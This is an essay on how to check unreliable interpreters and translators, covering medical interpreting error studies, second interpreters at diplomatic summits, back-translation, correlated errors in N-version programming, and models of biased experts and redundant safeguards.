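# Checking unreliable interpreters: second interpreters, monitors, back-translation and cross-examination

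## How interpreters fail and why the listener cannot tell

An interpreter renders speech from one language into another, and a translator does the same for written text. Courts, hospitals and foreign ministries depend on both, but most of the people who use them cannot judge the result because they do not know both languages. These institutions have therefore developed several checks. A delegation brings its own interpreter to sit opposite the other side's. A court appoints someone to listen and object to errors. A researcher has a translation translated back into the original language and compares it with the original. More recently, people have begun to run one text through several machine translation systems to see whether the outputs agree. All of these checks are comparisons, and how much they can reveal depends a good deal on how the interpreter went wrong.

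The principal is the person or delegation that relies on the interpreter, such as a doctor, a defendant or a foreign minister. The rendering is what the interpreter or translator produces in the other language. In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses after a sentence or after several minutes, and the interpreter then renders the passage. This strains the interpreter's memory but lets the whole room hear the original. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter renders the speech while the speaker is still talking, usually from a booth into earphones. This relies less on memory but splits the interpreter's attention, and listeners wearing earphones hear little of the original because the interpreter's voice covers it.

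### What the principal hears

A doctor who examines a patient through an interpreter does not know whether the interpreter has accurately conveyed her words to the patient or the patient's words to her. The patient does not know either. Usually only the interpreter understands what both of them say, which is why *Interpreting for Soviet leaders*, a study of the memoirs of Kremlin interpreters, treats the interpreter as a third participant with power over the outcome.

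The principal can judge a rendering only indirectly, by whether the interpreter sounds sure, whether the rendering is about as long as the original, and whether the answer fits the question. A bad rendering can pass all three tests. In a scripted scene recorded for *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), a clinician asks about black stools or bright red blood in the stool. The interpreter asks only about the blood, and the patient answers no. The clinician hears a prompt, sensible denial of both symptoms, though nobody asked the patient about black stools. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, a study of interpreted dementia assessments, reports a similar exchange from a real assessment. The clinician asked whether the patient had lost interest in their looks, but the interpreter turned this into a statement that the patient no longer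 cared about them. The "no" that came back went into the assessment as the answer to the clinician's original question.

The memoirs suggest that principals judge interpreters largely by manner. A. H. Birse, who interpreted from Russian for Churchill, thought an interpreter should inspire confidence so that his chief would not be distracted by wondering whether he was being understood. Hitler thought highly of Eugen Dollmann, his occasional interpreter from Italian, for capturing the whole tone of a speech, although Dollmann said he was not known for literal translation. A listener who needs an interpreter from Italian cannot judge whether the tone matches the original.

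In *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters*, Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) studied 32 visits by Spanish-speaking patients to a public hospital clinic in California, recorded in 2005, after which patients and clinicians rated the interpreter. The untrained interpreters (four adult children and a nurse) rendered more than half of the coded passages inaccurately, about twice the professionals' rate. Clinicians' ratings showed no significant difference between the types of interpreter, even though clinicians can generally tell when the interpreter is a relative. Patients rated professionals on a video screen highest, which may have been partly due to shorter waits, but gave professionals in the room and untrained interpreters identical scores. Coders working from the bilingual transcripts did find a difference, rating the untrained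 interpreters below the video professionals at conveying what clinicians meant. The result is suggestive at most, because two of the groups had only five visits each and the questionnaire asked about listening and explaining as well as accuracy, but it would be hard to detect errors using ratings like these.

The written record may not help either. Rabotin's group tested ambient AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. They planted 20 interpreter errors in five English–Spanish scenes, and the two products repeated 11 and 12 of them in the notes (9 and 11 on a stricter count). Ten of the planted errors were in rendering the patient's words, and the products repeated 8 and 10 of these. When the interpreter left out a question about black stools, both notes recorded that the patient denied having them. One product recovered a few things that the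 interpreter had dropped, such as a patient's wheezing, apparently from the Spanish on the recording. The recording could therefore be used to check the interpreting, but someone who later read only the note would have no reason to consult it.

### Four kinds of failure

Many failures are honest errors. The interpreter mishears or picks the wrong word, believes the rendering is right, and would sincerely say so if asked. A patient in the California study said that he was short of breath and that his chest did not hurt, but the interpreter told the doctor that he had chest pain. In another visit, the physician said that the patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter said every four, which could come to 6 grams of acetaminophen a day instead of 4. False fluency, the researchers' name for making up a term, is a borderline case, because an interpreter who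 invents a word probably has some idea that it is wrong and might admit it if asked at once. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* gives the example of "ear-o" for the Spanish *oreja*.

Interpreters also leave things out when a speaker says more than they can remember. One clinician in the same study said that the patient had no infection, that everything else looked good and that he had gone to surgery for the problems on his face, and then asked what had happened with that. The interpreter rendered the surgery and the question but left out the good news. Parente, Robles and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Team Practices and Interpreter Alterations on Family-Centered Rounds*, studied ten recorded hospital rounds with Spanish-speaking families. They found that the more sentences the medical team spoke before pausing, the more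 information the interpreters left out, along with expressions of support and partnership. Time on the job makes this harder. Loyola University New Orleans' *Competence*, a page in a desk manual for lawyers, says that errors rise sharply at about twenty minutes, and tired interpreters tend not to notice their own decline. An interpreter who has left something out may be able to report that something is missing, but she can seldom report what it was because she no longer remembers it.

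Simultaneous interpreting may reduce errors by putting less strain on the interpreter's memory. IMIA, an association of medical interpreters, summarises an experiment by Gany and colleagues that ran four scripted consultations through four methods of interpreting. The other methods had a twelvefold higher rate of potentially significant medical errors than remote simultaneous interpreting. The simultaneous visits were also shorter, at 12.7 minutes against 18.2 for the next fastest method. But the experiment covered only sixteen consultations, and one of the slower methods used untrained interpreters, so memory cannot explain the whole gap.

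Interpreters who soften a speaker's words do so knowingly, out of tact or fear. According to the Soviet diplomat Oleg Troianovskii, Anthony Eden, speaking to Zhou Enlai at Geneva in 1954, compared what he saw as Chinese ingratitude towards the Americans to a dog biting the hand that feeds it. Eden's interpreter moderated the words so much that they passed almost unnoticed. Fear also led dragomans, the local interpreters of the foreign embassies in Constantinople, to soften messages. *English Dragomans and Oriental Secretaries* (Berridge, 2003) quotes a British complaint of 1819 about a dragoman who "may not choose or who may not dare" to deliver a message at full strength. An interpreter who softens a message knows what the speaker said and could report it, but whether he will depends on who is asking and how answering could harm him. Viktor Sukhodrev, who toned down a tirade by the Soviet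 head of state Voroshilov to Nehru in 1960, reported it in a memoir of 1999.

An interpreter who deliberately distorts replaces the speaker's content with his own. He may do so out of loyalty. When the Soviet premier Kosygin wrongly claimed in London that Gerald Brooke, a Briton arrested in the USSR for smuggling anti-Soviet literature, was a spy, Sukhodrev corrected him on his own initiative. Troianovskii used to drop some of Khrushchev's references to God as unsuitable for a communist leader. In a clinic, the most common form is for the interpreter to answer the doctor's question himself instead of putting it to the patient. In the California study, this happened in 16% of the coded passages with untrained interpreters and 1% with professionals. A well-meaning interpreter might admit to any of this. One who works for the other side or has taken a bribe also knows what he changed, but asking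 him is useless because he intends to hide it. The memoirs contain little hostile distortion, but this doesn't show that it is rare. Interpreters seldom admit in print to betraying a principal, and the study of these memoirs points out that the writers had reasons to flatter themselves.

### Measured error rates

The best numbers on unchecked interpreters come from medicine, because researchers there have recorded real visits, transcribed both languages and marked each departure from the original. The largest count here is from *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012). It uses visits recorded over 30 months in the two biggest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts: 20 with professional interpreters, 27 with untrained ones and 10 with no interpreter. Nápoles and her co-workers divided their transcripts into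 passages, each ending where a speaker paused or another began, and had four bilingual coders agree on every one. In the newest study, *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (2026), Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues gave 14 recorded passages of doctors' speech to qualified interpreters in six languages.

| Study | Material | Errors | Judged to matter clinically |
|---|---|---|---|
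| Flores and colleagues | 57 emergency visits, Spanish | 1,884, or about 33 a visit | 18% of errors |
| Nápoles and colleagues | 32 clinic visits, Spanish | 27 a visit; 30% of passages | 7.1% of errors |
| Parente and colleagues | 10 hospital rounds, Spanish | 72% of segments altered | 29% of segments, potentially for the worse |
| Feinberg and colleagues | 84 renderings, six languages | 20% linguistically wrong | 4.8% of renderings |

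The figures in the last column are hard to compare. An earlier, smaller study by Flores's group, published in 2003, also found about 31 errors a visit. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* reports that 63% of those errors had potential consequences, and its own emergency department data gave about 50%. Interpreters did not improve enough between 2003 and 2012 to explain the differences. The paper attributes them to the different mix of untrained interpreters in each sample, which may be part of the reason, but the studies also measured errors differently. Flores counted errors with any potential consequence, while the California figure covers only those that two internists rated moderately or highly significant. Some studies give percentages of errors and others percentages of segments. An "alteration" is not always a fault, since the interpreter changed something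 for the better in 9% of Parente's segments. The raters also judged an error's possible effect on the patient from a transcript, without observing its actual effect.

Counts of interpreting errors are reliable only as rough estimates. An interpreted medical visit contains dozens of departures from what was said, most of them harmless. In a routine clinic visit, one or two are errors that the doctor would want to know about. In the emergency rooms Flores studied, there were about six such errors per visit.

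Training reduces errors more than experience does. Among Flores's professionals, those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for the rest, and 2% of their errors had potential consequences, compared with 12%. Years on the job made no significant difference. The improvement also varies by type of error. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of the field, reports that false fluency fell from 32% with untrained interpreters to 14% with professionals, while omission fell only from 46% to 42%.

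Average error rates also hide differences between interpreters. Feinberg's interpreters produced four clinically wrong renderings out of 84, three of them by the Amharic interpreter, while the researchers found no errors by the Arabic interpreter. (Google Translate's voice mode got 28 of the same 84 clinically wrong.) The test was easy on the interpreters, who worked from recordings. The researchers judged the renderings by having other people translate them back into English, so those people may have made a few of the errors. But a principal gets one interpreter and has no way of knowing how accurate that person is. The interpreter is often not a professional. *Interpreter Use and Challenges in Primary Care*, a survey of physicians published in August 2026, found that 51 of 76 in private practice regularly used relatives or bilingual staff, and only 21 of 74 regularly used professionals.

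None of these rates carries over directly to a courtroom or a summit. A head of government's interpreter is much better than a patient's son, but a single word at a summit may matter far more. In court, an interpreter who gets every fact right can still do damage. The Loyola manual warns that changing the tone of a witness's answers also changes how believable the witness seems.

### Detecting, correcting and deterring

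A check can detect, correct or deter errors, and it may be good at one of these but poor at the others.

Detection means that somebody learns that the rendering differs from the original. The coders in California detected the four-hour Tylenol dose, but only on a transcript, after the patient had gone home with the instruction. Late detection is still useful to a court that can hear a witness again or an embassy that can change its interpreter. Correction also requires that someone have the right version and that the principal accept it before acting on the wrong one, which generally means interrupting.

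Deterrence acts earlier, by influencing the interpreter's choices, so it can prevent only failures that involve a choice. An interpreter who expects somebody to compare versions has a reason not to soften or distort. The same expectation may lead a careful interpreter to stop a long-winded speaker before the passage becomes too long to remember. Deterrence does very little to prevent honest errors, because the interpreter doesn't realize she is making them. It also requires that the interpreter know about the check, but a principal who suspects deliberate distortion and wants to catch it may prefer to keep the check secret.

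Feinberg and her co-authors recommend teach-back, in which the clinician asks the patient to repeat the instructions. With an honest interpreter, this would very probably have caught the Tylenol error in time to correct it, because the patient would have said "every four hours" and the interpreter would have passed that on. But the patient's answer comes back through the same interpreter, so one who had changed the dose on purpose could change it back.

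## Why a second version exposes errors, and when it does not

### The king and his translators

Ancient writers explained the origin of the Septuagint, the earliest Greek translation of the Hebrew scriptures, with a story about a king who did not trust his translators. Ptolemy of Egypt wanted the scriptures for his library in Alexandria, and the people of Jerusalem sent him seventy elders who knew both languages. The second-century bishop Irenaeus writes in *Against Heresies (Book III, Chapter 21)* that the king feared they would confer and conceal the truth, so he separated them and had each one translate all the books. When they reassembled and read out their versions, the wording was identical from beginning to end, and the audience concluded that God had inspired the translation.

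In an older account, which Sefaria's *Letter of Aristeas* dates to the second century BCE, the translators are not separated. In the text on IntraText, they work together in a house by the sea, "comparing their several results and making them agree", and the king's librarian Demetrius has the agreed version copied out. According to COJS's *The Letter of Aristeas*, Demetrius had asked for six men from each tribe so that there would be a "text agreed by the majority" to examine. Most scholars regard the story as fiction, according to Myrtlefield House's *Aristeas and Septuagint Studies*, but a king could use either procedure. Separating the translators gives him several versions to compare, while letting them confer gives him one agreed text.

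Translators who confer can catch one another's mistakes, and one may know a word that the others do not. But the king receives only one text, so he cannot see which passages they disagreed about, or whether a senior translator persuaded the rest. If they have agreed to deceive him, seventy-two translators are no better than one. Separate versions give him something to compare. Irenaeus's king should still have been suspicious of seventy identical texts. Competent translators who work apart choose different words, so identical texts would normally point to copying, or to a plan made before the translators left Jerusalem. Versions that agree in meaning but differ in wording are better evidence of accuracy.

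Separating translators stops them from conferring, but it does not make their errors independent. Errors are independent if learning that one version is wrong at some point does not change the probability that the other is wrong there too, or P(A | B) = P(A), where A and B stand for an error in each version. Translators who have never met may make the same mistake because they learned Hebrew from the same teacher or are reading the same damaged manuscript. Two interpreters in separate booths may both hear "fifty" when a speaker mumbles "fifteen". Comparing versions does not reveal these shared errors, because the interpreter and the checker have made the same mistake.

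### How much error a check leaves

Suppose that an interpreter gets a proportion *e* of utterances wrong, and that a checker who knows both languages listens and corrects her. A proportion *s* of the interpreter's errors are shared errors, and the checker lets all of these pass. She could notice the remaining 1 − *s*, but her attention wanders, so she catches only a proportion *d* of them and misses 1 − *d*. The error rate after the check is therefore

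*e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)]

Suppose the interpreter gets 5% of renderings wrong (*e*), close to the 4.8% that Feinberg's group judged clinically wrong, and the checker catches 80% of the errors she does not share (*d*). If they share no errors, the check leaves 5% × 0.2, or 1%, of renderings wrong. If the checker shares 40% of the interpreter's errors (*s*), it leaves 5% × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 2.6%. The values of *d* and *s* are only illustrations, but across a wide range of them, an equally attentive checker can leave more than twice as many errors when she tends to make the same ones as the interpreter.

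Making the checker more attentive does little to catch shared errors. If the checker shares 40% of the interpreter's errors, catching all the rest still leaves 2%. A checker who shares only 20% and catches 80% of the rest leaves 1.8%. A principal who has a choice should probably prefer a checker with a different background to a slightly more attentive one who trained alongside the interpreter.

Checkers also raise false alarms by objecting to acceptable renderings. Suppose an interpreter with a 5% error rate renders 200 utterances, getting 10 wrong and 190 right. A checker who shares none of the interpreter's errors catches 8 of the 10. If the checker also objects to 2% of the correct renderings, she raises about 4 false alarms, so about a third of her objections are mistaken. If she shares 40% of the interpreter's errors, she catches only about 5 and still raises about 4 false alarms.

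The principal cannot tell which of the checker's objections are correct. If he accepts them all, and each false alarm replaces a good rendering with a wrong one, he ends up with about 6 errors in 200 utterances instead of the 2 that the checker missed. The check has then reduced the error rate from 5% to 3%, not to 1%. In practice, many false alarms would only replace one acceptable wording with another, which takes time but does no other harm. False alarms make up a larger share of the objections as the interpreter gets better. An interpreter with an error rate of 1% makes only 2 errors in 200 utterances, but the same checker would still raise about 4 false alarms.

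### Two versions and three

These calculations assume that the checker has the final say. Without that rule, a disagreement between two versions doesn't show which one is wrong. If two interpreters work side by side, each with an independent error rate of 5%, exactly one of them will be wrong in 9.5% of utterances (2 × 5% × 95%). In each of these cases, either interpreter is equally likely to be at fault, so a principal who picks one at random does no better on average than with a single interpreter. The principal needs either someone to decide, as the language arbiters did at the Tokyo war crimes trial, or a way to avoid choosing between the versions.

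Engineers have built systems that respond to a disagreement between two versions without deciding which is right. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red if they disagreed. Both designs work because the system can do something safe when the programs disagree. A diplomat in doubt can similarly ask the other side to repeat the sentence, but a court listening to a recording of a dead witness can't ask the witness to repeat anything.

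A third version allows a majority vote. If each of the three versions has an independent error rate *e* of 5%, the vote goes wrong when two or all three are wrong, which has a probability of 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or about 0.7%. This calculation assumes that all wrong versions are identical. Two wrong interpreters may instead say different things, in which case there is no majority and the principal at least knows that something is wrong.

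Shared errors undo part of this gain. If all three interpreters share 30% of their errors, they are unanimously wrong in 1.5% of utterances, and voting cannot correct those errors. Their other errors sometimes coincide too, which adds nearly 0.4 percentage points and brings the total to just under 2%. Five independent versions would reduce the error rate to about 0.1%, but with 30% shared errors, five or even fifty versions would still leave 1.5%.

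### An experiment with 27 programs

Software engineering provides the best-known experiment on how often people who work separately make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams separately write their own versions of the same program. The system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's output. Advocates of the method expected the versions to contain different mistakes, so that two would seldom fail on the same input.

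Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, already tested on several million cases.

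Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases if their failures had been independent. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The common faults that the researchers had analysed all appeared at both universities, so similar teaching at one university does not explain the excess.

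About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Part of the task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. They also suggested that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same mistake. Interpreters face similar difficulties, such as a double negative or a word that resembles one in the other language but means something else.

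The result angered supporters of the method. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students objected that the programming had been casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered about five years after their first paper, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also said they could find no evidence that the UCLA study cited against them had tested for independence. Finally, they cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which describes a NASA experiment led by David Eckhardt using twenty programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, Eckhardt's group,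 which included one of their critics, followed a method much like the one the critics recommended and still found that failures were not independent. The reply gives only one side of a bitter dispute, but its point about Eckhardt's experiment is hard to rebut.

Voting still helped considerably. A single version failed on average 700 times in a million cases, while three versions voting together failed 40 times. But if the versions had failed independently at the same average rate, voting would have left only one or two failures in a million.

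These numbers do not transfer directly to interpreting. All 241 outputs of each program were either true or false, so two versions that were wrong about the same output had to agree. A sentence can be misinterpreted in many ways, so two interpreters who both get it wrong will often give different versions, which exposes the problem. Shared errors are therefore probably less common among interpreters than joint failures were among these programs. But a principal cannot find out how common they are by comparing his interpreters. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures only because they had the 28th program to compare with, and they criticised earlier experiments that had treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. A principal with two interpreters always has to treat agreement as correct, so he can count their disagreements but not the errors they share.

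In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the reliability that life-critical software needs. The subject has become topical again because AI has made programs easy to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Separate AI systems also make correlated errors.

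### Opposed interests in place of honesty

The calculations so far assume that errors are accidental. An interpreter who distorts on purpose chooses which passages to distort, and two working together can choose the same ones. Even if the principal cannot find an honest checker, he may be able to find one who wants the opposite of what the interpreter wants.

The economists Krishna and Morgan analysed this situation in *A model of expertise* (2001). A decision maker has to act on a fact she does not know. Two experts know it, but each is biased and wants her decision to be higher or lower than it would be if she knew the truth. They speak one after the other, and neither can prove what he says.

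If two experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never beneficial. Suppose a seller relies on interpreters to learn what a foreign buyer will pay. The buyer says 100, but the first interpreter wants a low price and says 80. A second interpreter who also wants a low price has no reason to object. The seller learns nothing from their agreement, because they would have agreed on 80 whether or not the buyer had said it.

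Consulting two experts with opposite biases is always beneficial. A second interpreter who wants a high price will dispute the 80. He would like to say 120, but the first interpreter would dispute that. Neither is honest, but a figure they both accept is more credible than a figure from either one alone. One round does not bring out the whole truth, because each expert can still shade his report somewhat. Krishna and Morgan found that a longer debate, in which the first expert can rebut the second, may do so. A principal should therefore let the first interpreter answer the second's objection before deciding whom to believe.

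Irenaeus used a related argument about motive to defend the Septuagint's "virgin" in Isaiah 7:14 against two later translators, Theodotion and Aquila, who had written "young woman". He argued that the Jewish elders who translated the Septuagint had chosen their word long before there were any Christians, so nobody could suspect them of choosing it to please Christians. A reader does not need to know Hebrew to follow this argument.

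Opposed interests protect only against deliberate distortion. Both experts in the model know the truth, but two hostile interpreters who mishear a number in the same way will agree on the wrong number in good faith. Interests that are generally opposed can also coincide at a particular moment. When Eden's interpreter toned down his remark about the dog at Geneva, a Chinese interpreter who wanted the conference to go smoothly might have been glad to let it pass. Bribing both interpreters also gives them a shared bias, even if their biases were originally opposed.

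Whether to look for opposite biases also depends on how the principal decides. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a later paper, examines a principal who delegates the decision to the experts. A second expert can then be useful even if he is as biased as the first or more so, and the principal prefers equal biases to opposite ones. Most people who use interpreters keep the decision to themselves, so Krishna and Morgan's model fits them better.

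### When checkers rely on each other

All of this also assumes that the interpreter and the checker each work as carefully as they would alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned a similar assumption about nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts had urged Congress to add guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce.

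Sagan gave three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe, which the design researcher Don Norman summarises in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). One accident can disable all the supposedly separate safeguards, much as a second interpreter fails to expose an error that both interpreters make. People who feel safer take more risks. And people who know that others are also checking tend to check less carefully, which Sagan calls social shirking. Norman's example is Genesis, a NASA spacecraft that crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. He suspects that the problem survived partly because there were so many reviewers, which is plausible but can't be established from one crash.

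*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) gives a clearer case. Two pilots each had to confirm the identity of some helicopters. The second pilot could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The same misunderstanding can easily happen in interpreting, because a checker who agrees usually says nothing, and so does one who has stopped listening closely.

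Shirking changes the numbers that go into the formula. Suppose the interpreter relaxes because somebody will correct her, and her error rate rises from 5% to 8%. The checker relaxes because the interpreter is a professional, and now catches 50% of the errors he could notice instead of 80%. If 40% of the interpreter's errors are shared, so that the checker can't notice them, the rate after the check is 8% × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 5.6%. This is worse for the principal than the 5% rate the interpreter had without a checker.

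It is uncertain whether people relax that much. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, two are 84% effective together, five are only 56% effective, and six are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much this result depends on subtracting a fixed amount for each added guard. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the total rises well above Sagan's peak and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there well past 15 guards, where his chart ends. Bunn noted that no public data showed which curve was right. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated the problem and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons. Common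 causes of failure made the system backfire and shirking made that worse, but greater risk-taking did not make it backfire. However, a simulation only works out the consequences of such assumptions and does not measure how much real guards relax.

Bunn's curves are the more reassuring ones for a first check on an interpreter, since two guards do better than one even in Sagan's model. The main danger is adding a third or fourth checker and expecting each to be as useful as the first.

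Adding people also adds potential traitors. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* gives Sagan's example of extra bodyguards, each of whom might be an infiltrator. Bunn replied that a bigger force can better withstand a traitor, because one among twenty guards makes little difference to a fight. A bigger force can also keep two people present wherever one alone could cause a catastrophe. Bunn's answer works for the accuracy of interpreting, since several honest interpreters can contradict a dishonest one, but not for secrecy, because a single interpreter can give a secret away.

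Bunn proposed collecting the missing data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already had to undergo. A principal could test a checker similarly, by having the interpreter make a few deliberate errors and counting how many the checker reports. But guards know when a mock attack is taking place, and Bunn expected them to shirk less during one, so the checker would have to be unaware of the test.

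## Each delegation brings its own interpreter

When two leaders who do not share a language negotiate, each normally brings an interpreter. One would be enough to carry the conversation, since every interpreter knows both languages, but having two gives each delegation someone working for it who can recognise a mistranslation. The two governments do not have to agree on a neutral expert, because each interpreter has a reason to challenge a distortion that would hurt his own side.

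### Who renders whose words

Government Executive's *The Strange, High-Pressure Work of Presidential Interpreters* explains that at American summits, each interpreter normally translates what their own leader says. When the American president pauses, his interpreter translates his words into Russian. The Russian interpreter has also heard the English and doesn't have to translate it, so he can compare the two versions. When the Russian president answers, his interpreter translates the answer into English, and the American interpreter listens and compares.

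Under this rule, the checker always works for the person an error would mislead. If the Russian interpreter makes an offer sound more generous than it was, the Americans might act on it, but their own interpreter has heard the original Russian.

The rule also has advantages besides checking. A president's interpreter reads the same briefing books as the president and can catch a slip before translating it. Harry Obst interpreted from German for seven presidents and later ran the State Department's Office of Language Services. In WSHU's *Trump's Recently Disclosed Putin Conversation Is 'Nixon All Over Again'*, he recalls whispering to Reagan that the treaty under discussion was SALT II, not SALT I. A president's own interpreter is also more likely to deliver a harsh message without softening it. In December 1983, Vice President George H. W. Bush went to El Salvador to warn its military commanders,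 who sat with weapons on their laps, about death squads. According to WHYY's *The pressures of being an interpreter at a high-stakes summit*, Bush swore at them, and his State Department interpreter, Stephanie Van Reigersberg, kept the swearing in her Spanish translation. A local interpreter might well have toned it down, as the dragomans in Constantinople did.

An interpreter who knows what her principal means can also avoid giving accidental offence. When Reagan welcomed Gorbachev to Washington in 1987, he said that the visit brought together adversaries, not allies. The Russian word for adversaries, *protivniki*, sounds like a word for "disgusting", so his interpreter, Dimitry Zarechnak, used the Russian for "competitors" instead. Gorbachev nodded slightly. As with Eden's remark at Geneva, the milder wording suited both sides, so a Soviet interpreter who noticed the change had little reason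 to object.

The main drawback is that the interpreter often has to translate into a language that is not her first. On the first day of Jimmy Carter's visit to Poland in 1977, his interpreter turned "when I left the United States" into "when I abandoned the United States", and Carter had a different interpreter by the second day.

In the opposite arrangement, each interpreter translates the other side's words for her own principal. The president then hears everything from his own employee, who has no motive to mislead him unless someone has bribed or threatened her. This protects him against deliberate distortion without any need to compare two versions. It protects him less against honest mistakes, because the only other interpreter in the room works for the speaker and may keep quiet about an error that helps the speaker.

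Delegations have also let the host's interpreter translate a visitor's speech because the interpreter sounds better to an audience in his own country. During Nixon's trip to Moscow in 1972, Viktor Sukhodrev, the leading Soviet interpreter, interpreted Nixon's televised address into Russian. The columnist William Safire wrote that Sukhodrev dramatically conveyed Nixon's mood, and that apparently nobody had told him not to do his best. In Beijing that year, the American interpreter Charles Freeman worried about a banquet speech in which Nixon planned to quote Mao's poetry, because only someone who knew the poems well could turn the English quotations back into Mao's own Chinese. Ji Chaozhu, Premier Zhou Enlai's interpreter, took over at the Americans' request. *Understanding High-level Interpreting in the Cold War*, by Baigorri-Jalón and Fernández-Sánchez, describes both episodes. These were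 public speeches, so an error would have embarrassed Nixon but would not have committed him to anything.

### How the other interpreter corrects an error

Obst began with only six months of training, and more experienced interpreters on the other side helped him. They did not react to minor mistakes, but when he made a serious one, they stared at him and raised their eyebrows, which gave him a chance to correct himself. If he could not find the mistake, he shrugged and they helped.

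A stare from the listening interpreter is an easy way to correct the other one. It does not interrupt the meeting or embarrass anyone, and ignoring small mistakes keeps false alarms down. But this method depends on the two interpreters treating each other as colleagues, and the principals may never learn that anything went wrong. A president whose interpreter needs correcting several times an hour would probably want to know. A stare is also useless against an interpreter who has changed something on purpose, so the listening interpreter then has to tell his own principal.

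Leaders sometimes openly call on the other side's interpreter. In the summer of 1985, when a Soviet interpreter was having difficulty during a visit by American senators, Gorbachev reportedly suggested that the senators' interpreter, Zarechnak, could help (Los Angeles Times, *2 Leaders Will Get Simultaneous Translations*).

The best-known slip came in 1990, at talks between Bush, by then president, and Gorbachev in the White House Cabinet Room. They were discussing Open Skies, a proposal to let each side fly over the other's territory to check compliance with arms control agreements. The Americans wanted the inspecting country, the "verifying party", to supply the aircraft, while the Soviets wanted the inspected country, the "verified party", to supply it. Gorbachev's interpreter, Igor Korchilov, said "verifying" instead of "verified", which made Gorbachev appear to concede the American position.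 Everyone in the room froze and turned to Korchilov, and Gorbachev quickly denied having said it.

The correction came within seconds, before anyone could act on the error. But Korchilov's account, as WHYY retells it, doesn't credit any particular interpreter with the correction. The slip drew attention because it amounted to a large, unexpected concession. Gorbachev may have understood the English, since the Los Angeles Times had reported in 1985 that he understood it well and often corrected his interpreter. He may also have reacted to the faces around the table. An error in a less contested detail, such as the number of flights, would have surprised nobody, and catching it would have depended much more on someone following both languages closely.

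The error also favoured the Americans, so their interpreter had less reason than usual to point it out. He would still have been wise to do so, because the Soviets would have disowned the concession as soon as they saw it in a draft treaty. When Korchilov apologised to both presidents, Bush told him to relax, because at least he hadn't started World War III.

### Leaders who went without

Neville Chamberlain had no interpreter of his own on 15 September 1938, when he went to Germany to avert a war over the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking border area of Czechoslovakia. He and Hitler talked for three hours at Hitler's house near Berchtesgaden, with only Paul Schmidt, chief interpreter of the German foreign office, also present. Phillips (2018) writes in *Eighty years ago, Chamberlain's visit to Berchtesgaden starts a process* that the small number was supposed to make the talks personal.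 But nobody in the British party knew German well enough to interpret anyway. The party did not include the Foreign Office's German speakers, because too many of them had reservations about appeasement.

Chamberlain's party therefore lacked an interpreter partly because the people who could have done the job disagreed with his policy. *I Knew Him When*, a contemporary newspaper article by someone who had known Schmidt, called him brilliant and very discreet, and said the two leaders could exchange ideas only through him. Schmidt may well have translated everything correctly, but Chamberlain had no way to tell.

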